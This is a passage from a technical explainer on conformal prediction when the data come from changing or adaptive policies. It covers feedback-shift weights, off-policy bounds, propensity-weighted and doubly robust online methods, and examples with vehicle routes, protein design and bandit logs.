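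*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a similar exception for reweighted bounds. A large ratio matters less than its size suggests if it occurs only in a subgroup that makes up well under α of the new episodes. A team can also avoid large ratios by limiting how much more likely each action may become than under a safe policy, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does.

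### Limiting how far the environment can move

The policy ratio and the change in action shares are useful only if each action keeps leading to the same distribution of costs. A pedestrian who steps back when a car speeds up violates this assumption if the log records only slow cars. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* handles this case by limiting how far the pedestrian's path can move in space.

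The car plans its whole sequence of controls before an episode, and a fixed predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path. The score is the largest distance between the forecast and the real path during the episode. The method runs the current plan many times and computes a conformal quantile q of the scores. The planner then keeps the car a safe distance from a tube of radius r around the forecast.

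If the plan changes, the pedestrian's path may change too. The method assumes that it shifts by at most a constant β times the size of the update, where size means the largest difference between the old and new controls at any step. The score can then grow by at most the same amount, so a safe radius for the new plan is

r_new = q + β × (size of the update)

This applies adversarially robust conformal prediction, which maintains coverage when an adversary perturbs each outcome by a limited amount. Here the policy update causes the perturbation.

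The constant comes from following a small change through the episode. A different control moves the car, the car's new position moves the pedestrian, and both differences carry over into later steps. For each link, the method needs a Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Over T steps,

β = (L_yx A + L_yu)(1 + L_yy + … + L_yyᵀ⁻¹), with A = L_xu(1 + L_xx + … + L_xxᵀ⁻¹)

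x is the car's state, y is the pedestrian's state and u is the control. L_yx, for example, is an upper bound on how strongly the car's state affects the pedestrian's next state. After 100 steps, the first sum is 100 if differences in the pedestrian's position carry over without growing (L_yy = 1), and about 2,600 if they can grow by 5% per step (L_yy = 1.05), so long horizons are a problem for this method too. One can also estimate β from data, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

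The formula is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius and the radius depends on how much the plan changes. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition, solving the planning problem again for each candidate. A faster one assumes that the plan changes by at most a constant L_U per unit of radius. With κ = β × L_U, the new radius is

- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most the current radius r
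- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r

The second line requires κ < 1. In the paper's quadcopter experiment, κ was 0.6, the starting radius was 8 metres and the first quantile was about 1.31 metres. The rule reduced the radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres instead of 1.31. The rule magnifies increases. At this κ, if q is 0.2 metres above the current radius, the radius grows by 0.5 metres.

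The radius provably settles if κ is below 1/3 and some radius leads to a plan that needs exactly that radius. Apart from calibration noise, each update then multiplies the distance to that radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only for κ < 1/3. The quadcopter run was outside this range but still settled near 1 metre. This may be because updates that shrink the radius have a smaller factor in the proof, 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6.

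The guarantee holds for each update with 95% probability over the calibration runs. To achieve this, the method calibrates at a miss rate below 10%, about 6.1% with 1,000 runs and 1.3% with 200. Each update has a new 5% chance of a bad calibration set. Over 20 updates these chances can add up to 100%, so the proof no longer gives any assurance that all the certificates were correct.

The first experiment simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that ignores this reaction. The method kept coverage at its 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Recalibrating after each update without the extra margin let coverage fall to nearly zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the plan stopped changing much. Calibrating once and keeping the radius at about 0.54 improved the plan's objective value, but coverage collapsed.

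The quadcopter test, in which one drone flew among five others, is less informative about safety because all four rules avoided every collision, including those without the margin. The paper attributes this to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little between updates. The method reached the highest reward because its radius ended up smallest. The proof also covers only controls fixed before the episode, but the drone's safety filter chose each action from its current state.

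This approach requires a smooth response. But on the two routes, switching a trip from cautious to fast can change its cost by up to 10, so the margin would have to cover the whole range of costs.

### If the calibration episodes were also used for training

If the episodes trained the model that predicts costs, all three guarantees can fail even before the policy changes. A model that has memorised the log makes no errors on it, so the conformal quantile is zero and the bound equals the prediction, which may be too low for most new trips. The three limits cap only the extra loss from an update, so they do not correct for this problem. Barber and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to train on one half of the data and calibrate on the other. For a log with ten fast trips, that leaves about five for each purpose.

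If the log only influenced the choice of policy, the loss of coverage is smaller. Applying the total-variation argument to each possible log and then averaging shows that this loss is at most the average distance between the old policy and the one the learner would choose. The swap theorem still holds, but its distances now include the learner's reaction to the data, which makes them hard to calculate.

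The ratio bound still holds if b caps the ratio of every policy the learner might choose after any log. A cap computed only from the chosen policy is not enough. For example, the learner might move to 80% fast trips only after a log of 99 trips without a breakdown. If the team uses b = 8 after such a log and b = 1 after all others, it applies the strict calibration exactly when the log contains no cost above 1. The bound fails on about 25% of trips after such a log, and the miss rate averaged over all logs is about 10.6%, above the 10% target. If the team always uses b = 8, the average falls to about 1.2%, because every log with a breakdown gives a bound of 10. The bound still fails on about 25% of trips after a log without a breakdown.

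The interactive-planning method lets each new plan depend on the calibration runs used to set the radius, as long as the predictor was not trained on them. Its margin covers any change of plan, and its guarantee holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, however the planner uses them. Replacing worst-case limits like this with exact weights requires knowing how the learner would have changed if its data had arrived in a different order.

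## Can old episodes be reweighted when the policy was trained on them?

Yes, but the weights depend on what the learner would have done if the same episodes had arrived in a different order.

### One update trained on the log

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) derives the weights for a single update. Its main application is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes the next one to make. In its setting, called one-step feedback shift, a fixed policy first collects independent episodes. The learner then turns this log into a new policy, which chooses the action in the next episode. The cost of a given action follows the same distribution throughout. The learner can be any function from logs to policies, even one that reacts abruptly to a single episode, as long as it ignores the order of the episodes.

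An old episode's weight is still a ratio of two action probabilities, but the numerator comes from a different policy for each episode:

weight of episode i = π₋ᵢ(aᵢ) ÷ π₀(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action in episode i, π₀ is the old policy, and π₋ᵢ is the policy the learner would have trained on all the other episodes, including the newest one. The newest episode's weight uses the policy the learner actually trained. The newest cost is unknown when the bound is needed, so the method tries every candidate value, recomputes the weights for each, and keeps the candidate if it is at or below the weighted 90% quantile.

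The learner described earlier moves to 80% fast trips only after 99 trips without a breakdown. In the roughly 15% of logs with exactly one breakdown, it stays at 10%, and ordinary conformal prediction, which weights every trip equally, gives a bound of about 0.91. But if the breakdown had come last, the other 99 trips would have had none, and the learner would have moved to 80%, making a fast trip eight times as likely. Reweighting therefore gives the breakdown a weight of 8, which raises the bound to about 0.98.

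The exact weights help much less when the log contains no breakdown. Suppose the next trip is fast and the candidate cost is 10. If that trip had been in the log, the learner would have stayed at 10%, so each of the 99 old trips has a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 8. The old trips hold 93% of the total weight and all cost at most 1, so the quantile is at most 1. The prediction set therefore excludes a cost of 10, although 24% of the coming trips will cost 10.

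The exact weights raise average coverage over all logs from about 89.1% to just over 90%. Almost all of this gain comes from the higher bound after logs with one breakdown. The guarantee applies to average coverage, and the weights meet it by giving more conservative bounds after some logs to make up for failures after others.

Data splitting, which trains the new policy on one part of the log and keeps the rest for calibration, avoids the extra policies. The new policy doesn't depend on the calibration episodes, so the simple policy ratio is correct again, but only until a second update.

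### Which episode came last?

Prinster and colleagues extend the definition to multi-step feedback shift. A fixed policy collects the first episodes, and every later policy may depend on all earlier episodes. As before, the distribution of cost for a given action does not change.

As for a fixed change of policy, the weight of an episode is the probability that it came last in the unordered pile. If f is the joint density of the sequence, which measures how probable each ordering is, the answer for episode i is

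wᵢ = (sum of f over the orderings that end with i) ÷ (sum of f over all orderings)

Under multi-step feedback shift, f is the product, over all episodes, of the probability of each action given the episodes before it and the probability of each cost given its action. The cost probabilities are the same in every ordering, so they cancel. Computing the weights therefore requires the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions, but not the cost distribution, which is usually unknown.

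Suppose the vehicle takes the fast route on its first trip with probability 0.5. After a trip that cost less than 0.5, it takes the fast route with probability 0.8, and after any other trip, with probability 0.2. It makes three trips: a fast trip that cost 0.3, a cautious trip that cost 0.9, and a fast trip that cost 10 because the vehicle broke down.

| Order of the three trips | Action probabilities | Product |
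|---|---|---|
| fast 0.3, cautious 0.9, fast 10 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| cautious 0.9, fast 0.3, fast 10 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| fast 0.3, fast 10, cautious 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| fast 10, fast 0.3, cautious 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| cautious 0.9, fast 10, fast 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.02 |
| fast 10, cautious 0.9, fast 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.54. The cautious trip came last with probability 0.34/0.54, or 0.63, and each fast trip with probability 0.10/0.54, or 0.185. If the data were exchangeable, each probability would be one third. The cautious trip is most likely to be last because this rule tends to choose the fast route after a low cost and the cautious route after a high one, as in the table's third ordering.

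These probabilities can produce a bound from little data. Suppose the vehicle has made only the trips that cost 0.3 and 0.9, in that order, and is now on a fast trip for which the team wants an 80% bound. If the new cost is high, the weights are those above. The two old trips hold 81.5% of the weight, so the quantile is 0.9 and candidates above 0.9 drop out. If the new cost is low, a similar calculation gives the old trips only 72%, so the quantile is infinite and every low cost stays in the set. The bound is therefore 0.9, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would give an infinite bound with only two old episodes.

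This bound shows how little an average guarantee can ensure about a particular trip. A fast trip costs at most 0.9 with probability 63%, well below 80%. The method can exclude a cost of 10 only because this sequence of actions and costs is improbable under the rule.

### The theorem for any data distribution

Prinster and colleagues prove that a prediction set built with these weights has at least the target coverage for any joint distribution that has a density. The result holds for any number of calibration episodes and any score that treats the episodes symmetrically. The textbook version by Angelopoulos and colleagues also allows scores that depend on the order of the episodes.

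The proof fixes the unordered collection. The newest score then takes each value in the collection with the probability that the corresponding episode came last. By the definition of a quantile, this score is at or below the weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. This holds for every collection, so it holds on average over collections. The method replaces the unknown newest score with infinity, which can only raise the quantile.

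This argument does not assume exchangeability, which only makes the weights easy to compute because every episode is then equally likely to come last. If the team fixes a single change of policy in advance, the weights reduce to the policy ratios of Tibshirani and colleagues, and if the learner makes one update from the log, they reduce to the formula of Fannjiang and colleagues. The condition behind the 2022 proof cannot cover a second update, because it requires each policy to depend on all the other episodes as an unordered set, but the policy after the first update depends only on the episodes before it.

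### The cost of summing over orderings

Nobody can evaluate the general formula directly, because 100 episodes have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. Under feedback shift, the initial episodes all come from one policy, so their order doesn't matter. If the learner also ignores the order of its training data, each term depends only on which episodes fill the last few positions. With 99 initial episodes, this leaves 100 terms for the first new episode, 10,100 for the second, about a million for the third and 11 billion for the fifth.

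Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the d most recent episodes. Their algorithm takes an episode as the candidate for last place and computes the probability of its action under the policy trained on all the others. It multiplies this by a sum over the candidates for second-to-last place, each evaluated under the policy trained on the episodes that remain. It continues in this way to a depth of d levels. Starting from 16 calibration episodes, they measured the following times to compute the weights:

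| Depth d | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 microseconds |
| 2 | 96 microseconds |
| 3 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 4 | 32 milliseconds |
| 5 | 0.66 seconds |
| 6 | 14 seconds |

Beyond depth 2, each extra level takes roughly 20 times as long as the one before. At this rate, depth 8 would take about two hours. Sinkhorn scaling, which iteratively balances the rows and columns of a table, is another way to approximate such sums.

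The recursion does not work for every learner. The three-trip rule depends on the latest cost, so the order of the log matters and the calculation has to go through full orderings. The same is true of a policy that takes a gradient step after each episode, since its parameters depend on the order of the episodes.

Truncation also removes the exact guarantee. In the three-trip example, keeping only the last factor assigns probabilities of 0.167, 0.417 and 0.417 of having come last to the trips that cost 0.3, 0.9 and 10. The true probabilities are 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. This error is safe because it gives too much weight to the cost of 10. If the highest cost had come from the cautious trip, truncation would have given it too little weight, and the bound could have been too low. Keeping two factors restores the exact values, because the only factor dropped is 0.5 for either route.

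*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the total-variation distance between the distribution the method assumes and the true one. For truncated weights, it is enough to take half the sum of the absolute errors in the last-place probabilities and average it over all collections. In the three-trip collection this half-sum is 0.23, larger than most acceptable miss rates. The bound is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires the exact weights, which truncation was meant to avoid computing.

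### Protein design and active learning

The experiments in both papers use predictions of measured quantities rather than cost bounds, but the feedback has the same structure. The model's proposals correspond to the actions and the measurement to the cost.

Fannjiang and colleagues used a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, covering every combination of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions. All of them had been measured in the lab, so the researchers could check any protein the model proposed. In each run, they trained a regression model on 96, 192 or 384 randomly chosen proteins, then drew a new one with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ favors proteins with high predicted brightness more strongly. The target coverage was 90%, and they ran 2,000 trials for each setting.

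For blue fluorescence, coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the exact weights did not reach the target just by making intervals needlessly wide. But at the aggressive settings of λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals were uninformative because they contained the entire range of brightness in the data.

They also tried the simpler weights for a fixed shift, which ignore the feedback and have no guarantee here. These often produced larger sets than the exact weights, with coverage above the target. Whether ignoring feedback leads to too much or too little coverage depends on the learner. The two kinds of weights agree more closely when replacing a single training point changes the model less, for example with more data, stronger regularization or a smaller λ. For a stable learner, the simpler weights can therefore approximate the exact ones with less computation.

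The second test was on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with more than 8.5 million labelled sequences. That was enough data to train a neural network on one part and calibrate on 10,000 separate sequences. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost none of the proposed sequences received an infinite set up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did at λ = 7.

Prinster and colleagues repeated the fluorescence experiment with several model updates. In the first version, the model started with 32 proteins and retrained after each of five proposals, with λ = 8 and a 90% target. Over 1,000 runs, weights of depth 2 kept average coverage above 90% at all five steps for both colours. The one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below the target at the second, third and fourth steps, which suggests that correcting for only the latest update misses part of the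 accumulated shift.

A second version used a neural network, 32 proteins each for training and calibration, and ten proposals. Depths 3 and 4 kept coverage at the target throughout and gave nearly identical results, while the simpler methods fell below it. Some intervals were infinite. This happens whenever the newest point holds more than 10% of the total weight, because the method treats that point's score as infinite. More initial data tended to make the simpler methods worse, probably because a better model proposes more extreme proteins.

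The longest test was active learning, in which a model chooses which data points to have measured. Prinster and colleagues ran it on four datasets, covering aircraft wing noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments, with 350 runs on each. Each run began with 64 training points and 16 calibration points. The model then chose 70 more points, one at a time, favouring those it was most uncertain about, and a coin flip assigned each new measurement to the training or calibration set.

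Weights of depth 3 maintained the 90% coverage target across all 70 steps on all four datasets, while unweighted split conformal prediction, one-step weights and adaptive conformal inference lost coverage. The comparison with adaptive conformal inference is a little unfair, because 70 episodes are too few for its long-run guarantee to be informative at the step size used, 0.005. But larger step sizes tended to worsen its coverage on the wing data.

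A variant capped how strongly the model could favour any one point, which kept the newest point's weight below 10%. This removed every infinite interval without loss of coverage. On some datasets the model's accuracy improved more slowly at first, but for most the final accuracy was similar. The cap loosened as calibration data accumulated, so the model could explore more aggressively later.

These results support the truncated weights in small simulations with known sampling rules. They do not show whether truncation works after hundreds of updates or for policies whose episodes contain many actions.

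### What the method needs to know

Like the simple policy ratio, these weights require the outcome law to stay the same. If ice raises the fast route's breakdown rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the cost factors no longer cancel, and weights based on actions alone are wrong. Weighted test martingales, which track the evidence against the assumed weights over time, can detect such a change.

The team also needs the action probabilities, including those under policies that were never trained. For each reordering, it has to know which policy the learner would have produced and how often that policy would have chosen each action. With one update and 99 episodes, a direct calculation retrains the learner 100 times for each candidate cost. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, two standard prediction models, Fannjiang and colleagues derive a shortcut that needs 100 trainings in total. Even that takes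 a lot of compute for a large neural network, so splitting the data is more realistic.

If the system did not record its action probabilities, their ratios are often easier to estimate than the probabilities themselves, as Prinster and colleagues note.

Finally, the policies must still overlap. If the new policy uses a third route that the original policy could never have taken, the formula of Fannjiang and colleagues divides by zero, as the simple ratio does. The version by Prinster and colleagues can avoid the division, but if the newest trip is the first on the third route, it receives all the weight and the bound is infinite, which is valid but useless. Even with some overlap, a rare action can make the bound infinite. If only three of the 99 old trips took the fast route, a fast trip under a fixed move to 80% has about 15% of the total weight, so the 90% bound is infinite.

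### Choosing a policy by its bounds

The theorem applies to a learner whose update rule is fixed before the data arrive. The rule can be complicated and depend strongly on the data, because each ordering of the data still has a definite probability. If a team calculates bounds for several candidate policies and deploys the one with the most attractive bound, the weights don't account for that choice. A different ordering would have given different bounds, and the team might have deployed another policy. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that choosing a policy this way invalidates the sets' coverage guarantee.

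Choosing a policy by its bound can reduce coverage substantially, even when every bound is valid. Suppose ten candidate policies all have costs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the team calibrates each on its own 99 episodes. Each bound holds 90% of the time on average. If the team picks the policy with the lowest bound, it favours bounds that are low by luck, and that policy's bound holds only about 85% of the time.

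In principle, the team could treat the selection step as part of the update rule and include it in the weights, but the calculation would then be circular. The chosen policy depends on the bounds, the bounds depend on the weights, and the weights depend on which policy the team would have chosen after each reordering. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a similar fixed-point problem in a 2023 method by Stanton and colleagues for choosing experiments.

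The 2022 paper recommends choosing λ by comparing predicted quality with interval width, and suggests 4 or 5 for the virus sequences. This is a sensible way to find a promising setting, but if the team uses the same data to choose λ and compute the intervals, the theorem no longer guarantees 90% coverage for the chosen setting. The team can restore the guarantee by calibrating again on data not used in the choice.

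## What can logs written by a changing policy show about actions it rarely takes?

A log contains outcomes only for the actions the policy took. The weights from the previous section can be used with such a log to compute a bound for the policy's next episode, but a team that wants to compare actions needs a bound for each one, including those the policy rarely takes. How well the log supports these bounds depends on the logging policy, which is the policy that acted in the recorded episode, and on the propensity, which is the probability with which it chose the recorded action.

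### Predicting a new policy from an old policy's log

The simplest case has one fixed logging policy and one new policy. For this case, Taufiq and colleagues estimate their weights on one part of the log by modelling the logging policy and the distribution of outcomes for every action. Errors in the outcome model therefore affect the weights.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids the outcome model by selecting episodes. It draws an imaginary action for each logged episode and keeps the episode if the imaginary action matches the real one. The probability of drawing each action is proportional to its policy ratio. With an old share of 10% fast trips and a new share of 80%, the ratios are 8 for fast and 0.22 for slow. The imaginary action is therefore fast 97% of the time, and 80% of the kept trips are fast, matching the new policy. About 12 of 99 trips remain.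 Drawing the imaginary action from the new policy would make only 31% of the kept trips fast. Matches are more common in some contexts than in others, so weighted conformal prediction then corrects the mix of contexts.

If the propensities are known, this procedure reaches its target coverage at any sample size. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions on a short-video company's experiment on how often users search after a pop-up suggests it. Coverage was between 89.6% and 91.0%, with a target of 90%.

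These guarantees average over possible logs. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) gives one that holds for most individual logs. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and a contextual bandit is a problem with one action per episode. The method keeps each episode with probability equal to its policy ratio divided by B, the largest possible ratio. With B = 8, it keeps every fast trip and one cautious trip in 36, or one trip in eight overall. For 90% coverage on at least 95% of logs, it needs 29 kept episodes for calibration, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. That takes about 232 logged trips, not counting any used to train a predictor.

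All three proofs assume independent episodes from a single logging policy. Taufiq and colleagues use this assumption to apply one weight function to the whole log. Zhang and colleagues need it to give the kept episodes a common distribution, and Wan and colleagues need it to count misses with a binomial formula.

The selection step of Wan and colleagues can work without a fixed logging policy if the log records every propensity. Suppose the team computes each ratio from the episode's own propensity and uses a B at least as large as every ratio. Each episode then survives with probability 1/B, whatever the learner did before, and the surviving episodes are independent draws, as if the new policy had generated them. This requires that contexts and outcomes do not drift or react to the learner, and that the new policy does not depend on the calibration episodes. A learner's own next policy usually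 fails the last condition, because the learner trained it on those episodes.

### Episodes with many actions

In reinforcement learning, an episode is a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and its outcome is the return, the sum of its rewards. Zhang and colleagues extend their selection step by drawing an imaginary action at every stage and keeping only trajectories whose logged actions all match the imaginary ones. The number of kept trajectories falls exponentially with the number of stages. Their simulations had at most five stages, and they describe the method as inefficient for long horizons.

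Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, keep all trajectories and weight them. The weight of a return is the total probability, under the new policy, of all trajectories that add up to it, divided by the same total under the old policy. They also found that the usual score, which measures errors above and below the prediction together, keeps the interval centred on what the old policy would earn, so the interval has to become very wide to reach the new policy's returns. Calibrating the upper and lower errors separately, each at half the miss rate, lets the interval shift. In an inventory-control problem, their intervals were shorter than those of existing methods at the same coverage. The proof requires independent trajectories from one policy.

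*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a learned distribution of returns to cover returns over an unlimited horizon. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) covers logs in which each trajectory influences later policies, and is by its own account the first work on evaluating policies from such data in reinforcement learning. It estimates a policy's average return, not an interval for one episode. The selection step with recorded propensities would also give valid intervals from these logs, but it would discard nearly all the trajectories. If the new policy makes some actions 5% more likely at each of 100 steps, selection keeps one trajectory in 131.

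### Three ways to count coverage

In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a policy that keeps changing and takes one action per episode. Before the policy acts, their learner issues a separate bound for every available action. The policy then picks an action, possibly at random and possibly based on the whole history, and the learner observes only that action's outcome.

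Suppose half of all days are icy and the policy can see the weather. The fast route breaks down on 2% of dry days and 58% of icy days, an average of 30%. The policy takes it on 90% of dry days and 10% of icy days, so nine in ten fast trips in the log happened on dry days. Only 7.6% of all logged fast trips ended in a breakdown. A 90% bound based on these trips is 0.974.

| What one counts | Which trips count | Coverage in the example | Can the log show it directly? |
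|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run coverage | all trips, using the bound of the route taken | 90% | yes |
| Action-conditional coverage of the fast route | trips that took the fast route | 90% | yes |
| Counterfactual coverage of the fast route | all trips, as if each had taken the fast route | 68% | no |

Counterfactual coverage is the fraction of episodes in which an action's bound would have held if the policy had taken that action. For the fast route, it is 95% on dry days and 41% on icy ones. The log contains few fast-route trips on icy days because the policy usually avoids that route then. If a team treated the 90% coverage as a property of the fast route and sent more vehicles that way on ice, it would discover the mistake when vehicles broke down.

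Adaptive conformal inference guarantees long-run coverage only for the actions that the policy took, so it does not remove this error. Running the rule separately for each action brings action-conditional coverage to its target, but not counterfactual coverage.

Coverage can fall far below its nominal level. In one test of adaptive conformal inference by Qiao and colleagues, the policy could give an action a probability as low as 0.1%. For the worst-covered action, sets meant to cover 90% of the outcomes it would have had covered only about 42%.

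The coverage gap arises because the policy chooses actions based on contexts that also affect the outcome, and rarity alone does not cause it. In a test with five actions, the policy took two of them only through uniform random exploration, each in 5% of episodes. Adaptive conformal inference came within one percentage point of the target coverage for both. It missed the target by 18.6 points for the most common action, which the policy took in half of all episodes but chose according to context.

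### What the impossibility theorem covers

Qiao and colleagues prove that more data cannot close the coverage gap if each action's bound follows the quantile of that action's logged scores. Their proof constructs a case with two equally likely contexts and two actions. The logging policy takes each action with probability 3/4 in one context and 1/4 in the other. Outcomes are normally distributed around 5, and each action's outcomes vary less in the context where the policy prefers it. Three quarters of an action's logged outcomes therefore come from its less variable context, although that context makes up only half of all episodes. As a result, the logged quantile is too low, regardless of the amount of data.

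In the theorem, ρ is the largest total-variation distance between the outcome distributions of two actions in the same context. The expected gap for the worst action is at least a constant times ρ, minus a term for how poorly the bounds track the logged quantile. As tracking improves, that term vanishes, leaving a minimum expected gap proportional to ρ.

This result shows that some logs have a gap for one type of method, not that every log does, and it does not apply to methods that use the propensities. The guaranteed gap can be small. In the largest case of the construction, where one standard deviation is 1.25 times the other and ρ is about 0.11, a 90% bound that matched the logged quantile exactly would have 88% counterfactual coverage. The much larger gaps come from simulations with stronger differences. Selection by context can also make logged and counterfactual coverage differ, even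 when the actions are identical within each context and ρ is zero.

The team can also remove the problem by dividing each error by the correct standard deviation for its context and action. The scores then have the same distribution everywhere, so the construction no longer works. In a simulation, this reduced the gap of adaptive conformal inference from 0.283 to 0.007. Using a good estimate of the standard deviations, learned from past data, reduced it to 0.008. A team that can model the effect of the context this well hardly needs the corrections below.

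### Weighting each miss by its propensity

Propensity-weighted online conformal prediction (PW-OCP), the first remedy of Qiao and colleagues, gives each action a its own working level αₜ(a) and updates all of the levels after every episode:

αₜ₊₁(a) = αₜ(a) + γ(α − Zₜ(a))

The error signal Zₜ(a) is 1/πₜ(a) if the policy took action a and its bound failed, and 0 otherwise, where πₜ(a) is the policy's probability of taking a in that episode's context. The learner still takes the bound from the action's logged scores, but the weighted misses determine the level it uses.

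On average, Zₜ(a) equals the probability m that the bound for action a would fail, whether or not the policy takes that action. Both the average and m are conditional on everything the learner knows before the policy acts. The policy takes action a with probability πₜ(a), and the bound then fails with probability m. Zₜ(a) is 1/πₜ(a) if both happen and 0 otherwise, so its average is πₜ(a) × m × 1/πₜ(a) = m.

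The step from the second sentence of this calculation to the third assumes that, given the context and history, the failure probability is the same whether or not the policy takes the action. Qiao and colleagues state this assumption as the absence of unmeasured confounders. A driver who overrides the policy after seeing fog that the log does not record would violate it. The calculation allows outcomes to drift over time because it treats each episode separately.

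In the example, a breakdown on an icy fast trip counts as 10 misses because the policy takes such trips with probability 0.1. A breakdown on a dry fast trip counts as 1.11 misses. With the bound at 0.974, the signal averages 0.32, which is more than three times the target. The working level therefore falls until the bound jumps to 10. The bound then alternates between 10 and about 1, as it did under ordinary adaptive conformal inference.

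The guarantee has also become probabilistic, because the weighted signal is right only on average over the policy's random choices. If T is the number of episodes, K the number of actions and π_min the exploration floor, the smallest probability the policy ever gives to any action, then with probability at least 1 − δ every action's counterfactual coverage is within a constant times

√(log(2K/δ) ÷ (T × π_min))

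of the target, plus a term that is smaller when T × π_min is large. This product is the number of times that the policy can be expected to take an action it gives only the minimum probability. A floor of 1% makes 10,000 episodes worth about 100.

This result uses a step size proportional to √(π_min/T), so the team has to fix the number of episodes, T, in advance, and the guarantee holds only for that number. Qiao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method whose bounds stay informative most of the time can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

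The average coverage result holds even if the logging policy changes throughout. The further result that the bounds settle near the correct quantiles requires a fixed logging policy. For a policy that keeps learning, there is therefore no proof that the bound for any particular episode is close to the correct one.

### Adding a model of the misses

A rare action with a large weight makes the signal noisy, and wrong propensities make it biased. The doubly robust version, DR-OCP, starts from a model's prediction m̂ of the failure probability and corrects it only when the policy takes the action:

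Zₜ(a) = m̂ + (miss − m̂) ÷ π̂ if the policy takes action a, and Zₜ(a) = m̂ otherwise

In this formula, miss is 1 or 0 and π̂ is the estimated propensity. The average error of the signal is (m̂ − m)(π̂ − π)/π̂, where π is the true propensity. This error is zero if either m̂ or π̂ is exact, and small if both are roughly right.

Suppose the team wrongly believes that the policy is equally likely to choose either route on icy days. The true failure probability of the 0.974 bound is 0.59 on those days, but the propensity-weighted signal averages only 0.1/0.5 × 0.59 = 0.12. A doubly robust signal whose model predicts 0.55 averages 0.56.

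The main simulation had two contexts and two actions. In each context, one action's outcomes were centred on 0 and the other's were centred two standard deviations away. The policy mostly took the action centred on 0. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes. The table reports the gap between counterfactual coverage and the 90% target for the worst action. The second row gives results for an online version of the off-policy methods of Taufiq and Zhang, which takes a weighted quantile of each action's 500 latest scores.

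| Method | Correct propensities | Propensities wrongly assumed equal | Open Bandit, women's items | Open Bandit, men's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Weighted quantile of recent scores | 0.027 | 0.256 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| PW-OCP | 0.017 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| DR-OCP | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

Long-run coverage stayed almost exactly on target in every run of adaptive conformal inference, so the 0.252 gap was not visible in it. If the assumed propensities are equal, PW-OCP gives every miss the same weight, which removes its correction and leaves the same gap.

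The 0.030 figure depends on a good outcome model. The simulation had only two contexts, so the model could track the miss rate for each combination of context and action. In a test with ten contexts and equal assumed propensities, DR-OCP's gap was 0.058 when the model distinguished all ten and 0.306 when it lumped them together.

The gains nearly disappear on data based on the Open Bandit logs of the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. These outcomes are also partly synthetic, because Qiao and colleagues drew them from distributions fitted to real click rates. Adaptive conformal inference was already within 2.5 points of the target. Weighting did not reliably help and could do harm. When PW-OCP assumed equal propensities, its gap on men's items rose from 0.027 to 0.228, about nine times the gap without any correction. A team that does not trust its recorded propensities may do better without weights.

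In another simulation, bounds based on the true outcome distributions covered 97% of the logged outcomes, because the policy tended to choose each action in contexts where that action's errors were small. When a policy selects actions by context, logged coverage above the target can therefore be a sign that the bounds are correct. Adaptive conformal inference lowered logged coverage to exactly 90%, with sets only 72% as wide, and left a counterfactual gap of 0.233.

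### The price of exploration

All of these guarantees require the policy to give every action some probability in every context. Deterministic rules violate this requirement, including the upper-confidence-bound rule, which always takes the action with the best optimistic estimate. If a vehicle never takes the fast route on ice, the log is the same whether the vehicle would break down there on 2% of icy days or on all of them, and no weighting can recover the difference. Thompson sampling randomises by drawing a plausible model of the world and taking the best action under it. But as it becomes confident, the probability of a poor action shrinks towards zero and the weights grow without limit. Qiao and colleagues therefore exclude both rules unless the team adds forced exploration, for example by choosing uniformly at random in a small share of episodes.

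Exploration costs something. A vehicle that otherwise always takes the cautious route has an average cost of 0.5, and the fast route averages 3.35. A floor of 1% therefore adds about 0.03 per trip. Over 10,000 trips it yields around 100 fast trips, 30 of which end in a breakdown. In a simulation with ten actions, Qiao and colleagues measured the cost of exploration as regret, the average excess loss compared with the best action in each context:

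| Exploration floor | Gap of DR-OCP | Gap of the weighted quantile | Regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.226 | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.910 |

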